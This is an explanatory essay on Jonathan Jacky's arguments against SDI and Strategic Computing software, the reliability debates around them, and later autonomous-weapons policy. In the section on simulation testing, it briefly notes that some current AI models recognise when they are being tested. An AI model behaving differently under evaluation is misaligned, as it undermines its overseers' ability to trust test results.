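# Jonathan Jacky's software-reliability arguments and the later debates on AI safety and autonomous weapons

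## Jonathan Jacky, Star Wars and the Strategic Computing Program

Jonathan Jacky is an American software specialist who, between 1985 and 1987, published three texts opposing plans to put complex software and artificial intelligence in charge of military decisions. He was writing about two US programs that began in 1983. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), popularly called "Star Wars", was meant to produce a largely space-based defense against nuclear missiles. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, funded research on machine intelligence with military uses through the Strategic Computing Program.

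Jacky came to the subject from medicine. Jacky's résumé lists a bachelor's degree in biology and engineering from Caltech, a 1977 doctorate in physiology and biophysics from the University of Washington, and then programming jobs in that university's radiation oncology department, which treats cancer with radiation. From 1984 to 1991 Jacky was a research assistant professor there. Later Jacky took charge of the control software for a neutron-therapy machine, from specification through testing, and wrote a textbook on Z, a mathematical notation for stating what a program must do. Jacky's other projects include tools for testing software and checking proofs. Jacky retired from the university in 2022. Much of this expertise in safety-critical systems came after the weapons articles, so the articles don't reflect all of it.

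### The two programs

President Ronald Reagan announced the missile shield on March 23, 1983. *They Called It Star Wars* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2012) describes the announcement as a short, late addition to an otherwise routine defense address. Until then the United States had relied on the threat of retaliation to deter a Soviet attack. Reagan asked whether the country could instead "intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles before they reached our soil".

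Lasers and interceptors got most of the attention, but they are useless without battle management software, which tracks targets, assigns weapons to them and coordinates the defense. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) puts the program's spending at $22 billion over eight years. Cost estimates at the time ranged from $400 billion to $800 billion. The United States never built the shield.

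Strategic Computing was smaller and vaguer. In its founding plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the agency expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. The program eventually ran for ten years and cost about a billion dollars, as Issues in Science and Technology, in *Computer technology*, noted. DARPA wanted machines that could see, understand speech and ordinary language, and reason as human experts do. To get them it chose three demanding military projects, one for each service, whose requirements would "pull" the basic technology along:

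- The Army would get an autonomous vehicle that could sense its surroundings, plan a route and act on the plan.
- The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate", an assistant for aircrews who had more data coming at them than they could handle.
- The Navy would get a battle management system for a carrier group. It would take in uncertain data, forecast what was likely to happen, propose and compare courses of action, and explain its reasoning.

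These were demonstrations, not weapons on order, and DARPA chose them partly to win support. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's planners looked for projects that the new technology could plausibly support and that would also interest the military services. Finn and DuPont write that DARPA's managers saw the applications as a way to satisfy generals and justify the program to Congress. Still, DARPA's ambitions went well beyond driver aids to "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could scout and attack at long range.

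People constantly confused Star Wars with the Strategic Computing Program. The two had separate managements but overlapped in substance. DARPA gave missile defense as an extreme case of the need for machine intelligence, because events would move so fast that "almost complete reliance will have to be placed on automated systems". In a 1988 paper that Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s* quotes, Chris Hables Gray called the Star Wars battle manager a part of Strategic Computing conceptually, though not administratively.

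### Specification, testing and reliability

DARPA's plan also contains a story that helps explain the argument. It describes a recent war in which one side had a radar that locked on to aircraft and tracked them automatically. The radar was supposed to follow every maneuver, recognize countermeasures and keep its targets when the enemy dropped decoys. The enemy had the same type of radar and worked out how to defeat it. Their aircraft approached in groups of four and split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the group's average position until it had lost all four.

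If the four planes are one kilometer north, south, east and west of a point, their average position is that point, where there is no plane. When they are five kilometers out, the average is still the same point, so a radar that follows it isn't tracking any of the planes.

A specification is a statement of what a system must do, which programmers build from and testers check against. "Follow every maneuver" is too vague to program from, even though it seems to cover planes that split up. Before the code was written, someone had to decide what the radar should do when one group turned into four targets, and according to DARPA, the designers had not anticipated that question.

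A test runs the system on a chosen case and compares the result with the specification. Passing is good evidence about that case and cases like it. A thousand trials against planes that held formation would not have shown how the system handled planes that scattered. Realistic testing therefore means trying a system under the conditions it will face in use, and in war those include an enemy looking for cases the designers missed.

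A reliable program keeps doing what its users need across the conditions it encounters, including the ones nobody wrote down. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, can rule out mistakes in turning the specification into code, but it cannot supply a requirement that the specification left out.

Engineers repaired the radar by recreating the situation at home, writing and evaluating a fix, and flying the new software out to the field. This took several days even as a crash program. DARPA concluded that the military needed machines flexible enough to adapt on the spot. But the story supports the opposite worry just as well, because the radar's first realistic test was a battle. Its owners survived long enough to fix it, whereas a full nuclear attack would leave no time to fix a defensive shield.

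### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

When Jacky's first article appeared, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was already raising a version of this concern. CPSR grew out of a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, where some staff were alarmed about nuclear war. Its co-founder Severo Ornstein had done early work on SAGE, a computerized US air-defense system. The group took its name in 1982 and registered as a non-profit in 1983. Its model was Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members drew on their medical expertise to oppose nuclear war.

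CPSR's equivalent was knowledge of how computers fail. Drawing on interviews and the group's archives, Finn and DuPont found that CPSR differed from other anti-nuclear groups in its willingness to question the reliability of the technology itself. Its speakers told audiences that nobody could test the SDI system, that an unexpected form of attack might defeat it, and that such complex code could not be trustworthy.

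Members of the group disagreed about whether to tell the public that militarized computing was wrong, or only that it would not work. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman often led these discussions. Brian Cantwell Smith, the group's first president, strongly favored the technical argument. In practice, members discussed the morality of weapons at local meetings but kept to the role of computers in nuclear systems when they spoke in public.

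There were good reasons for that choice. Expertise gave CPSR a hearing that another peace group would not have had, and people with quite different politics could agree on the same claim about software. It also let CPSR gain allies such as David Parnas, a software engineer who advised the SDI program and did not share all of the group's objections to computers in nuclear weapons. But an objection based on what machines cannot do lasts only as long as the limitation does, whereas someone who thinks a weapon is wrong has no reason to change their mind when it starts working. The dispute also went beyond tactics. Finn and DuPont read the early technical documents as moral arguments based on expertise: the machine will fail unpredictably, so it is irresponsible to let it make decisions where failure would be catastrophic.

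Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made that argument against Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. A later version ran in a professional journal in February 1985, and Computers and People (1985) reprinted it that spring. The three writers objected to circular reasoning in DARPA's plan, not to the basic research or to military projects as such. According to the plan, faster battles push commanders to rely on computers, but existing computers cannot cope with surprise, so commanders have to rely on people. People cannot cope with the speed and complexity, so the military needs better computers. The three replied that in some situations there may be no way to decide reliably, "with computers or with humans".

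The critics cited the record of the US missile-warning system, which regularly gave false alarms. A moonrise set off one and a flock of geese another. A failing chip put false numbers into a message about how many missiles were coming, and an operator once mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, so the system treated a simulation as real. Each time, people with common sense had enough time to step in. Strategic Computing proposed to speed up the decision and hand more of it to machines that the critics thought had less common sense than a small child. This is a strong argument against removing people from the decision, but a weaker one against a machine that only advises, which is how DARPA presented the pilot's associate.

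### Jacky's three texts

Jacky has since collected the three texts on a web page with short summaries. The summaries were written decades after the texts and are not neutral, so they are a better guide to each text's subject than to its argument.

The first was "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute", published in *The Atlantic* in June 1985 (pages 18 to 30). In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky says it argued that computing and software would be a serious problem for SDI. He wrote for readers who knew nothing about programming, explaining both artificial intelligence and the problems of software reliability. The article also reported the "wide-eyed claims and predictions" people were making about AI at the time. A reader who had heard only those predictions would have no reason to distrust the shield. Jacky's summary gives no more detail on specification or testing. Parnas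 made the best-known arguments on those two points, that nobody could specify the battle management software with confidence or test it realistically.

Jacky believes that his June 1985 *Atlantic* article was the first in a popular publication to explain SDI's software problem. The better-known treatments came later. Parnas's *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* contains the essays that accompanied his June 28, 1985 letter of resignation from an SDI advisory panel. Lin's *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* appeared in *Scientific American* in December 1985.

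The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* had published the CPSR critique of Strategic Computing in 1984, before Jacky's article appeared. A newspaper had also reported one of the concerns about SDI more than a year before the article. In April 1984, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report that Ornstein, Smith and Suchman quoted, officials conceded to senators that striking Soviet missiles soon after launch might require a decision by computer. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2 for president. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake that provoked a real attack, and DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, replied that technology might make such a mistake impossible.

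That exchange was about who decides, not whether the software would work, so Jacky's narrow belief fits the known dates. Confirming it would take a search through the newspapers and magazines of 1983 to 1985. Coming first would not show influence either. Parnas did not need a magazine to learn about the problems, because he had sat on the advisory panel.

Jacky's second text, "Debate on Computing Requirements of Star Wars," reports on a debate at MIT about whether anyone could meet SDI's computing requirements. The Boston chapter of CPSR organized the debate, in which four prominent computer scientists took part, and the group's newsletter published the report that fall. The national press also covered the event, but Jacky was writing for fellow professionals and aimed to report more of what the speakers said and how the audience reacted.

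A video of the evening also survives. Bowyer, in *Video Review*, describes Michael Dertouzos of MIT opening with the basic scenario, including the need for a "consistent, distributed database", in effect a single picture of the battle shared by many computers. Parnas then argued that SDI would leave the United States weaker and that nobody could know it would work when needed. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and longtime critic of his own field, spoke next. The claims about testing and trust in this text are therefore the panelists', and Jacky's contribution was to record them.

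The third and longest text, "The Strategic Computing Program", is a chapter in *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*, a 1987 collection edited by David Bellin and Gary Chapman. Chapman was CPSR's executive director, and Ornstein and Parnas also contributed. In *Re: Computer enhancements of warfare*, a post to the online forum sci.military, Jacky (1989) called the book "quite partisan" but extremely thoroughly researched, and warned that many of the forum's readers might find it too political and philosophical.

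The warning fits Jacky's own chapter. Jacky describes it as an account of how DARPA launched American computer science research, and what happened when a formerly benevolent sponsor became "militant and politicized". It covers the criticism of the program and the Defense Department's "blustering" replies, and accuses the computer scientists who defended the program of "rationalizations, evasions, and misdirections". The complaint about trust now extends well beyond the limits of software to the experts, many of whom worked in a field that depended on military money. It is closer to the political side of CPSR's internal argument than to Smith's.

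The best surviving illustration of the testing problem is another forum post, from January 1989, in which Jacky described the Army's autonomous vehicle and referred readers to the chapter for more. As Jacky remembered the plan, the vehicle should have been crossing open country at about 40 kilometers per hour by 1989. In the trials Jacky had read about, it drove along a groomed track at a couple of kilometers per hour and had trouble staying on it. At the first demonstration open to the press, it ran off the road. These are a critic's recollections, and Jacky admitted not knowing how the planned obstacle tests had turned out. But the vehicle was struggling on a groomed track with no enemy, which is about as easy as a test can be.

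## Could the missile-defense software be specified and tested?

The Army could test its vehicle again after a failure, but a missile defense would have to work the first time it was used. Parnas explained in detail why nobody could count on that, and the steps below are his. Lin's article was headed by the more cautious claim that reliable software for such a defense "may be impossible".

### The critics' case

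Reagan had asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". A country that stopped relying on retaliation would need extremely high confidence in its shield, and Parnas argued that engineers had no way to get it:

1. The designers have to guess what the enemy will do. Fire-control software contains assumptions about how targets move, how often to sample the sensors and what to filter out as noise. The Soviet Union could change its missiles and decoys, even on the day of battle. It could also jam or destroy some of the defense's computers, so the programmers would not know which parts of their own system would still be running.
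2. Nobody can try the whole system under realistic conditions before a war. Parnas had worked on software for military aircraft, where even minor changes go through ground tests and then flight tests that come close to battle. Bugs still turned up in combat.
3. Nobody can repair it during the war. Military programmers make software reliable partly by fixing it in the field. Parnas described helicopters carrying them out to Navy ships, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that held computers in Vietnam. A missile attack would be over in less than an hour.

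Engineers can test a bridge under a sample of loads and extrapolate to others, because a slightly heavier truck bends the bridge slightly more. Parnas pointed out that software lacks this continuity, because a tiny change in the input can send a program down a completely different branch. To test every combination of 30 independent yes-or-no conditions, about a billion in all, a machine trying a thousand per second would need 12 days. With 60 conditions, it would need about 37 million years.

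Parnas didn't think mathematical proof would solve the problem. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and almost all of them assumed working hardware, whereas SDI's programs would have to run while an enemy was destroying their hardware. Machine-checked proof has advanced greatly since then, but it still can't make up for a specification based on guesses.

Some SDI officials put their hopes in artificial intelligence. Lin quoted Major Simon Worden of the SDI office as saying that human programmers couldn't write the software, so AI systems would have to write and debug it. Parnas expected the AI methods of the time to make matters worse. Developers questioned human experts, turned their rules of thumb into code and added another rule whenever the program failed on a new case, which produced a program whose behavior nobody could predict. Parnas also doubted that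 any human expert could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

### The defenders' replies

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought the critics were "claiming an authority they do not possess". In draft notes called *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no principle of computer science limits the size of program that people can make reliable. The designers hadn't yet chosen the sensors and weapons, so nobody knew what the programs would have to do.

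Parnas replied on RISKS, the online *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, that he had never said such a program could not be written and debugged (Neumann, 1985). His claim was "that we cannot know that the program has been debugged". McCarthy was right that no theorem rules out the software, but Parnas's claim did not depend on one. If nobody knows the requirements, that is a reason to distrust confident promises of success as well as confident predictions of failure.

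McCarthy also cited AT&T's program for electronic telephone switching, which was about ten million instructions long, the length that one official panel had forecast for SDI. He said that it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it end to end. He proposed to get the same result for SDI by using simulated environments harsher than the real one and computer-checked proofs.

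The Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of Congress, examined SDI in 1988 and concluded that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. In January 1990, a fault in a software update nonetheless disrupted AT&T's long-distance service for nine hours. All 114 switches had the same faulty program. When one switch recovered from a minor problem, its messages crashed neighboring switches, which then recovered and crashed others.

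That failure also bears on the defenders' most practical proposal. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, accused the critics of imagining one giant program in a central computer. The Pentagon by then preferred many small battle groups that would each defend their own sector. In a scheme called Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of small satellites, each with its own computer, would ram missiles independently. Some would waste shots on the same target, but by one early estimate, a defense with no coordination at all would need only 20 percent more weapons. The software would also shrink. The SDI office expected battle management to need four to six million lines of code, while the Navy's Aegis air-defense system already used about 16 million.

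This answers the objection about size quite well. It answers the objection about guesswork less well, because if a thousand satellites run the same program, a wrong assumption about decoys in that program affects all of them.

The Heritage Foundation argued that the software could be tested by simulation. Because a program can't tell a real attack from a simulated one, testers could run it through every kind of attack they could think of, likely or not. That premise was true of software in 1989, though some of today's AI models do recognize tests. The critics' concern was that the simulator's builders would share the designers' assumptions about the enemy, not that the program would behave differently in a test. If neither group thinks of a particular decoy, the program passes every simulated attack and fails in a real one that uses it. The radar's designers in DARPA's story had likewise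 failed to anticipate the enemy's maneuver.

Henry Spencer (1991), a programmer at the University of Toronto, made a better argument on RISKS in *Re: Predicting system reliability*. He was answering a claim that nobody could ever have reasonable grounds for trusting a system as complex as SDI. Spencer replied that no system for fighting a nuclear war had ever been tested under nuclear attack, including those credited with keeping the peace for 40 years. Engineers don't fly an airliner through the worst imaginable turbulence before selling it either; they test under milder conditions and extrapolate. Spencer suspected that people who demand a worst-case test often just want to cancel the project.

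Spencer was right that the lack of a test in a nuclear war isn't enough to condemn a weapon. But extrapolating from other tests depends on continuity, which Parnas said software lacks, and an enemy, unlike the turbulence an airliner meets, would look for weak points. One of Spencer's own examples shows the difficulty. A computer manufacturer ran huge batches of simulations every night, and the sudden load happened to expose a fault in widely used operating-system code that years of ordinary use had not revealed. The fault appeared only if an interruption arrived within a gap of about a hundred nanoseconds.

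The comparison with nuclear missiles, which the Heritage Foundation also made when it accused critics of a double standard, has another weakness. The United States flight-tests its missiles one at a time against fixed targets, and if a fifth of them fail, enough still arrive for retaliation. A missile defense has to handle whatever attack the other side launches, at a time the other side chooses.

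### A near-perfect shield and a modest one

The strength of the critics' case depends on what people want the shield to do. If the Soviet Union fired 1,000 warheads and the defense stopped 90 percent of them, a hundred would get through, which would be a catastrophe and nothing like what Reagan promised. But a Soviet general planning a first strike would not know which hundred would get through. McCarthy wrote in the notes that a defense need not be perfect to deter, and in a *Statement on SDI for RISKS* (1985) he called even partial protection good.

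Scattered bugs and occasional misses are therefore a problem only for the near-perfect shield, and most of the argument about confidence also applies only to it. A president has to know that the defense works before giving up retaliation, but an attacker may be deterred just by suspecting that it might work.

The case for a modest shield is weaker when a mistake could disable the whole system at once. The Office of Technology Assessment found a significant probability of "catastrophic failure", defined as a loss of at least 90 percent of performance, the first time anyone used the system in a real war. Some newspapers wrongly reported that the office had called such a failure likely. A defense against ten missiles from a small country would be just as useless if its software classified every decoy as a warhead. Still, fewer missiles and a less capable opponent make the specification easier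 to write and allow testers to come closer to staging the whole attack.

Lowering the system's goals also tempts planners to accept less reliability. The computer scientist Jim Horning spent a day in August 1985 with the advisory panel that Parnas had left, and reported the visit on RISKS. He had assumed that SDI needed unusually reliable software, but the panel treated reliability as something it could relax to make the job easier. Someone there suggested that the system didn't have to work as long as it was a credible deterrent. Horning wouldn't say that the software was impossible, because that depended on how much people asked of it. But he expected reliability to be the main sacrifice, since buyers can't see it before deployment and engineers can rarely add it afterward.

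### Why SDI ended

The government reduced the goal before it dropped the program. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI toward limited attacks, such as an accidental launch or a few missiles from a smaller country. In May 1993 the Clinton administration replaced the SDI office with an organization that gave priority to defense against shorter-range missiles. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, removing the main reason for the shield. The enormous expected cost and the immature space weapons had also weakened support in Congress.

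Software was one of the doubts about SDI but not the official reason for ending it. The critics had a more visible effect on the design. Horning found that the panel agreed with Parnas that existing techniques could not produce the software in the original plan, and two members said they would not be satisfied with a recommendation that ignored the critics. Later in 1985, the panel's report recommended the decentralized design that the Heritage Foundation went on to defend.

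### Missile defenses since SDI

The Patriot missile system, though much smaller, soon showed how the critics' three steps can work in practice. The Army had designed Patriot mainly to shoot down aircraft, but used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Its software counted time in tenths of a second and multiplied the count by a stored value for one tenth. Binary arithmetic can't represent one tenth exactly, and the stored value was too small by about 0.000000095. After 100 hours the count was 3.6 million, so the clock was off by about a third of a second (3,600,000 × 0.000000095 = 0.34). A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time.

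The designers had not expected a battery to run for days without a restart. On February 25, the battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, had been running for about 100 hours. It searched the wrong part of the sky for an incoming Scud and never fired. The Scud killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. The Army already knew about the drift and had written a correction, which reached Dhahran the next day.

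Since 2004, the United States has also kept interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a few long-range missiles from a country such as North Korea. From 1999 to the end of 2023, this system hit its target in a little over half of its intercept tests. Lockheed Martin is developing a successor. Novelly (2026) reports in *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* that motor problems had delayed the new interceptor by 18 months.

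In these scripted tests, the organizers choose the target, its path and any decoys, and the crews know that a launch is coming. A hit is still strong evidence that sensors, software and interceptor can work together well enough for one object to strike another in space, which many people once doubted. It is much weaker evidence of reliability. A system that hits only 55 percent of the time will hit every target in about one in 20 series of five tests, so even five hits in a row would be consistent with a wide range of hit rates.

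Commanders can make up for misses by firing more interceptors. If each has a 55 percent chance of hitting, four will all miss about 4 percent of the time, as long as each miss has a separate cause. If all four head for the same decoy, a fifth probably will too. Scripted tests can include only the decoys that the organizers thought of.

Golden Dome, the current US project, revives the larger ambition. President Donald Trump's order of January 2025 called for a defense against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by major powers. The first stage is much more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, said in September that it would concentrate on surprise strikes against the country's leaders and attacks by "rogue" states. The Pentagon plans to finish that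 stage by 2028, mostly by connecting existing systems, and to add newer technology in a second stage by 2035. The second stage would take the program from the kind of shield that SDI's critics found hardest to rule out to the kind they attacked.

The program is at least testing its software early. One of its first two large tests took place at White Sands, New Mexico, in June. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) quotes the vice director, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, as saying that the program wants "to learn where failure is" and will hold bigger and more complex tests over the next year. Looking for failures is the right aim. By November the deputy director said the command-and-control system had "passed with flying colors", but DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) noted that details of the tests were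 hard to obtain. Outsiders can't judge the result without knowing what the system was tested against.

The weapons are further behind. *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* (Scoles, 2026) describes a constellation that does not yet exist. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests of components such as propulsion and data links. In flight tests starting in 2027, the contractors will have to send an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting a warhead among decoys.

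Officials also disagree about what the shield will cost. Guetlein says $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would carry out all of Trump's order, but the Pentagon has refused to brief it on the actual design. For 2027, the Pentagon requested about $17 billion, nearly all of it through a one-time spending bill. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* that the Republican-led Senate committee reviewing the request said this approach "threatens" the program's success. The committee offered about $9.8 billion through the regular budget instead.

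### Software for a radiation machine

Jacky's later work dealt with software that could be specified and tested, though medical software failed too. Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation-therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and several of them died. Two of the accidents happened in Washington, the state where Jacky worked. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that blocked the beam when the settings were wrong, but the Therac-25's maker relied largely on software to do this.

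One fault appeared only when an operator corrected a mistake in the treatment settings within about eight seconds, so experienced operators triggered it but slow typists never did. Another involved a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program skip a safety check. Someone could have watched the machine work correctly 255 times without seeing this fault.

So testing can miss faults even in a machine that treats one patient at a time. But after two accidents in Tyler, Texas, the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator practiced the correction until they could type it fast enough to reproduce the fault. The maker then knew what to fix, and hospitals could stop treating patients with the machine until the maker fixed it.

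In the 1990s Jacky's group wrote a new control program for the University of Washington's neutron-therapy machine. They worked out the requirements with the machine's users and wrote much of the specification in Z notation. The machine also had hardware interlocks that didn't depend on the program. The new program was first used to treat patients in 1999.

The group had advantages that SDI's programmers would never have had. The machine was already in the building, and its users could explain what they needed. Physicists could measure the beam as often as they liked without a patient in the room. No one was trying to defeat the machine. If something looked wrong, the program could turn off the beam and the patient could come back another day, but a missile defense that shut down during an attack would have failed.

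## Should a weapon choose its own targets, and will people check it?

A missile defense that mistakes a decoy for a warhead wastes an interceptor. A battlefield weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank kills the passengers. Jacky took up this problem on March 13, 1987, in a forum post that RISKS Digest (1987) carried three days later. *U.S. News & World Report* had just run a cover story on "smart" weapons, and Jacky complained that it blurred three different kinds:

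- Precision-guided weapons: a soldier selects the target and guides the weapon all the way to it, for example by keeping a laser on it. Jacky thought these often worked well, though the soldier may have to stay exposed during the whole flight.
- "Fire and forget" weapons: a soldier selects the target, but the weapon guides itself. Jacky thought the best ones depended on targets that made themselves conspicuous, such as enemy radars, whose signals a missile can follow.
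- Autonomous weapons: no soldier picks the target, because the weapon does that too. Jacky had "a lot of trouble with this one".

The magazine described a bomb that would carry a stick-figure picture of a target, such as a railroad bridge, and fly a planned route until it detected a match. Jacky's objection was mainly technical. He doubted that image recognition was good enough, and wondered if a reporter had taken the idea from DARPA's 1983 plan.

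Another weapon, the Army's SADARM, seemed closer to completion. An artillery shell would release small munitions that drifted down on parachutes, scanned for the "telltale signatures" of self-propelled guns and fired a slug of metal through the vehicle's roof. Jacky asked what these signatures were, and whether this kind of weapon could distinguish tanks from trucks and jeeps.

Whether a weapon should choose its own targets depends on where the army uses it. Suppose its sensor correctly flags 99 percent of tanks and wrongly flags 1 percent of other vehicles. In a desert with ten tanks and ten trucks, it will rarely flag a truck. On a road with ten tanks and 1,000 other vehicles, it will flag about ten tanks and ten other vehicles, so about half the weapon's targets will be wrong.

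Jacky also complained that the article only quoted a supporter and a critic. He thought one of them might simply be right, and that somebody should be able to design a test to find out. This is more hopeful than Parnas's position on missile defense, and reasonable, since an army can try an anti-tank shell on a range many times before a war. The tests still have to include the trucks, and somebody has to play an enemy who adapts.

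Jacky also asked whether AMRAAM, a fire-and-forget missile for fighter aircraft, was "for real". The missile entered service in 1991, and many air forces now use it.

### Three ways to draw the line

Twenty-five years later, Human Rights Watch (2012) called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", which could choose and fire on targets without human intervention. Two days later, the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

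Both definitions depend on who selects the target, which is the question Jacky raised. Jacky's post is therefore an early example of the distinction, but not a source for it. Anyone who sorts weapons by how much they do on their own is likely to arrive at something similar.

The definitions differ on borderline cases. Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by whether a person must approve each attack, can only override the machine, or has no part in the decision. It also counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was too slight to matter. The Pentagon's "semi-autonomous" category covers fire-and-forget weapons and weapons that attack a specific group of targets an operator has selected.

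Jacky called SADARM autonomous because each munition finds its own gun. A Pentagon lawyer could call it semi-autonomous if an officer had already chosen the group of guns. The bridge bomb is also ambiguous, because a person has selected the target if the picture shows one particular bridge, but the bomb selects it if any bridge will do.

The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Testers must also show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an adaptive enemy. This is close to the test Jacky wanted, except that the Pentagon evaluates its own weapons.

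### What became of Strategic Computing

DARPA was already trying to build weapons of the kind Jacky doubted. In the summer of 1986 it added a "smart weapons" project to Strategic Computing and hired seven teams led by major defense contractors. According to Roland and Shiman's DARPA history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), the plan was to build an unmanned aircraft that would attack targets far behind enemy lines and a bomb that could find its own way. CPSR had predicted that DARPA's work on an autonomous land vehicle would lead to something like this. Strategic Computing never produced such a weapon.

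The vehicle did better than Jacky's 1989 recollections suggest. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country on a route it had planned itself, steering around gullies, bushes and rock outcrops. In a formal demonstration that November, it averaged 14 kilometers per hour, four more than DARPA required, and reached a top speed of 20. It also avoided plastic trash cans in the road at up to eight kilometers per hour.

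A review panel visited the next day. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, praised the builders' efforts but said demonstrations were driving the project too much. The builders were looking for existing techniques that would get them through the next demonstration, instead of using the new research the vehicle was supposed to encourage. DARPA dropped the performance milestones and canceled the vehicle in April 1988. The Army had shown little interest. One officer, who mistook the test vehicle for a weapon, complained that it was huge, slow and painted white.

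Roland and Shiman write that almost no one noticed when Strategic Computing formally ended on June 30, 1993. The program had some successes. By 1987 a planning system for the Navy did in 90 minutes what took the Pacific Fleet's staff about 15 hours. Speech recognition also made good progress, and a program for planning military transport proved valuable in the 1991 Gulf War.

Computer vision was one of the biggest disappointments. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, concluded that the program's AI worked in carefully defined settings but did not scale to general use. As late as 1991, Carnegie Mellon's researchers reported that no single vision system could handle every kind of road, let alone every outdoor environment. Software with that limitation was far from being able to distinguish an army's truck from a farmer's.

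So Jacky's doubt about image recognition was sound in 1987. The cancellations are weaker evidence for it, because the program also had deep budget cuts, frequent management changes and, in the vehicle's case, no customer. The doubt also did not have to hold forever. A later Carnegie Mellon vehicle drove at up to 62 miles per hour on a highway using neural networks, a technique that Strategic Computing had discounted.

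### Recognizing targets in 2026

Neural networks running on a computer small enough for a cheap drone can now find vehicles in live video, so the bridge bomb no longer sounds far-fetched. In Ukraine, an operator can pick a vehicle on a screen and let the drone steer itself through the last stretch, even after jamming has cut the radio link. In Jacky's terms, this drone is a fire-and-forget weapon, because a person still selects the target.

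Drones that select their own targets are rarer. Human Rights Watch (2014) wrote that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that activists say that armed drones have struck targets independently in a few conflicts, but that militaries have not deployed them widely.

Smoke, camouflage and decoys still cause mistakes, and even a weapon that recognized trucks perfectly could not identify who was inside one from that alone. A truck may carry soldiers, refugees or soldiers trying to surrender, and telling them apart may require knowing what happened an hour earlier. Jacky's question about telltale signatures has a much better answer for tanks than it did in 1987, but civilians may have no such signature.

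### The case for letting the weapon choose

Jacky thought the magazine was especially good on why armies wanted these weapons. West Germany had the world's lowest birth rate and expected its pool of draftees to shrink by nearly half by 1994. No American president was likely to bring back the draft and send a much larger army overseas. Harold Brown, a former defense secretary, said, "We've got to choose quality over quantity." The weapons also let soldiers take cover sooner, because they don't have to guide a missile to its target.

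Another reason to let weapons choose their own targets is speed. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so navies have long used defensive guns that can fire automatically. A newer reason is jamming, because a drone that needs an operator's permission to attack is useless once it loses contact.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might make fewer mistakes than people, because a robot doesn't need to protect its own life and can hold its fire until it is more certain. People do make mistakes under pressure. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system correctly showed the plane climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending to attack.

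That case is a good reason to heed a machine's data, but not yet a reason to let the machine fire, because the machine could not identify the plane as an airliner. Arkin's claim is about future robots, and someone would have to demonstrate their abilities. Jacky wanted tests to settle this kind of dispute. A fair test would compare the robot with soldiers using the best available equipment, not with soldiers at their worst.

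### What the campaign added

The campaign against autonomous weapons added objections that don't appear in Jacky's post. These go beyond reliability, so a good enough test result would not end the argument.

One objection to letting a weapon choose its own targets comes from the law of war. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Applying the second rule requires judging a particular attack at a particular moment, and programmers can't easily write that judgment down in advance.

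Human Rights Watch also asked who would answer for an unlawful killing. A commander might not have foreseen what the weapon would do, its programmers might not have intended it, and nobody can punish a machine. If nobody faces consequences, the law deters less. Supporters of autonomy reply that a commander who launches a poorly tested weapon is responsible for that choice. This argument works for reckless commanders, but less well when everyone followed the rules and the weapon still attacked the wrong people.

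The most sweeping objection appeals to human dignity, and better software can't resolve the disagreement over it. On this view, letting a machine decide to kill a person is wrong even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, because the machine cannot understand what it is taking away. Critics answer that the victim of a careless artillery barrage isn't treated with much dignity either, and that saving more civilians should come first.

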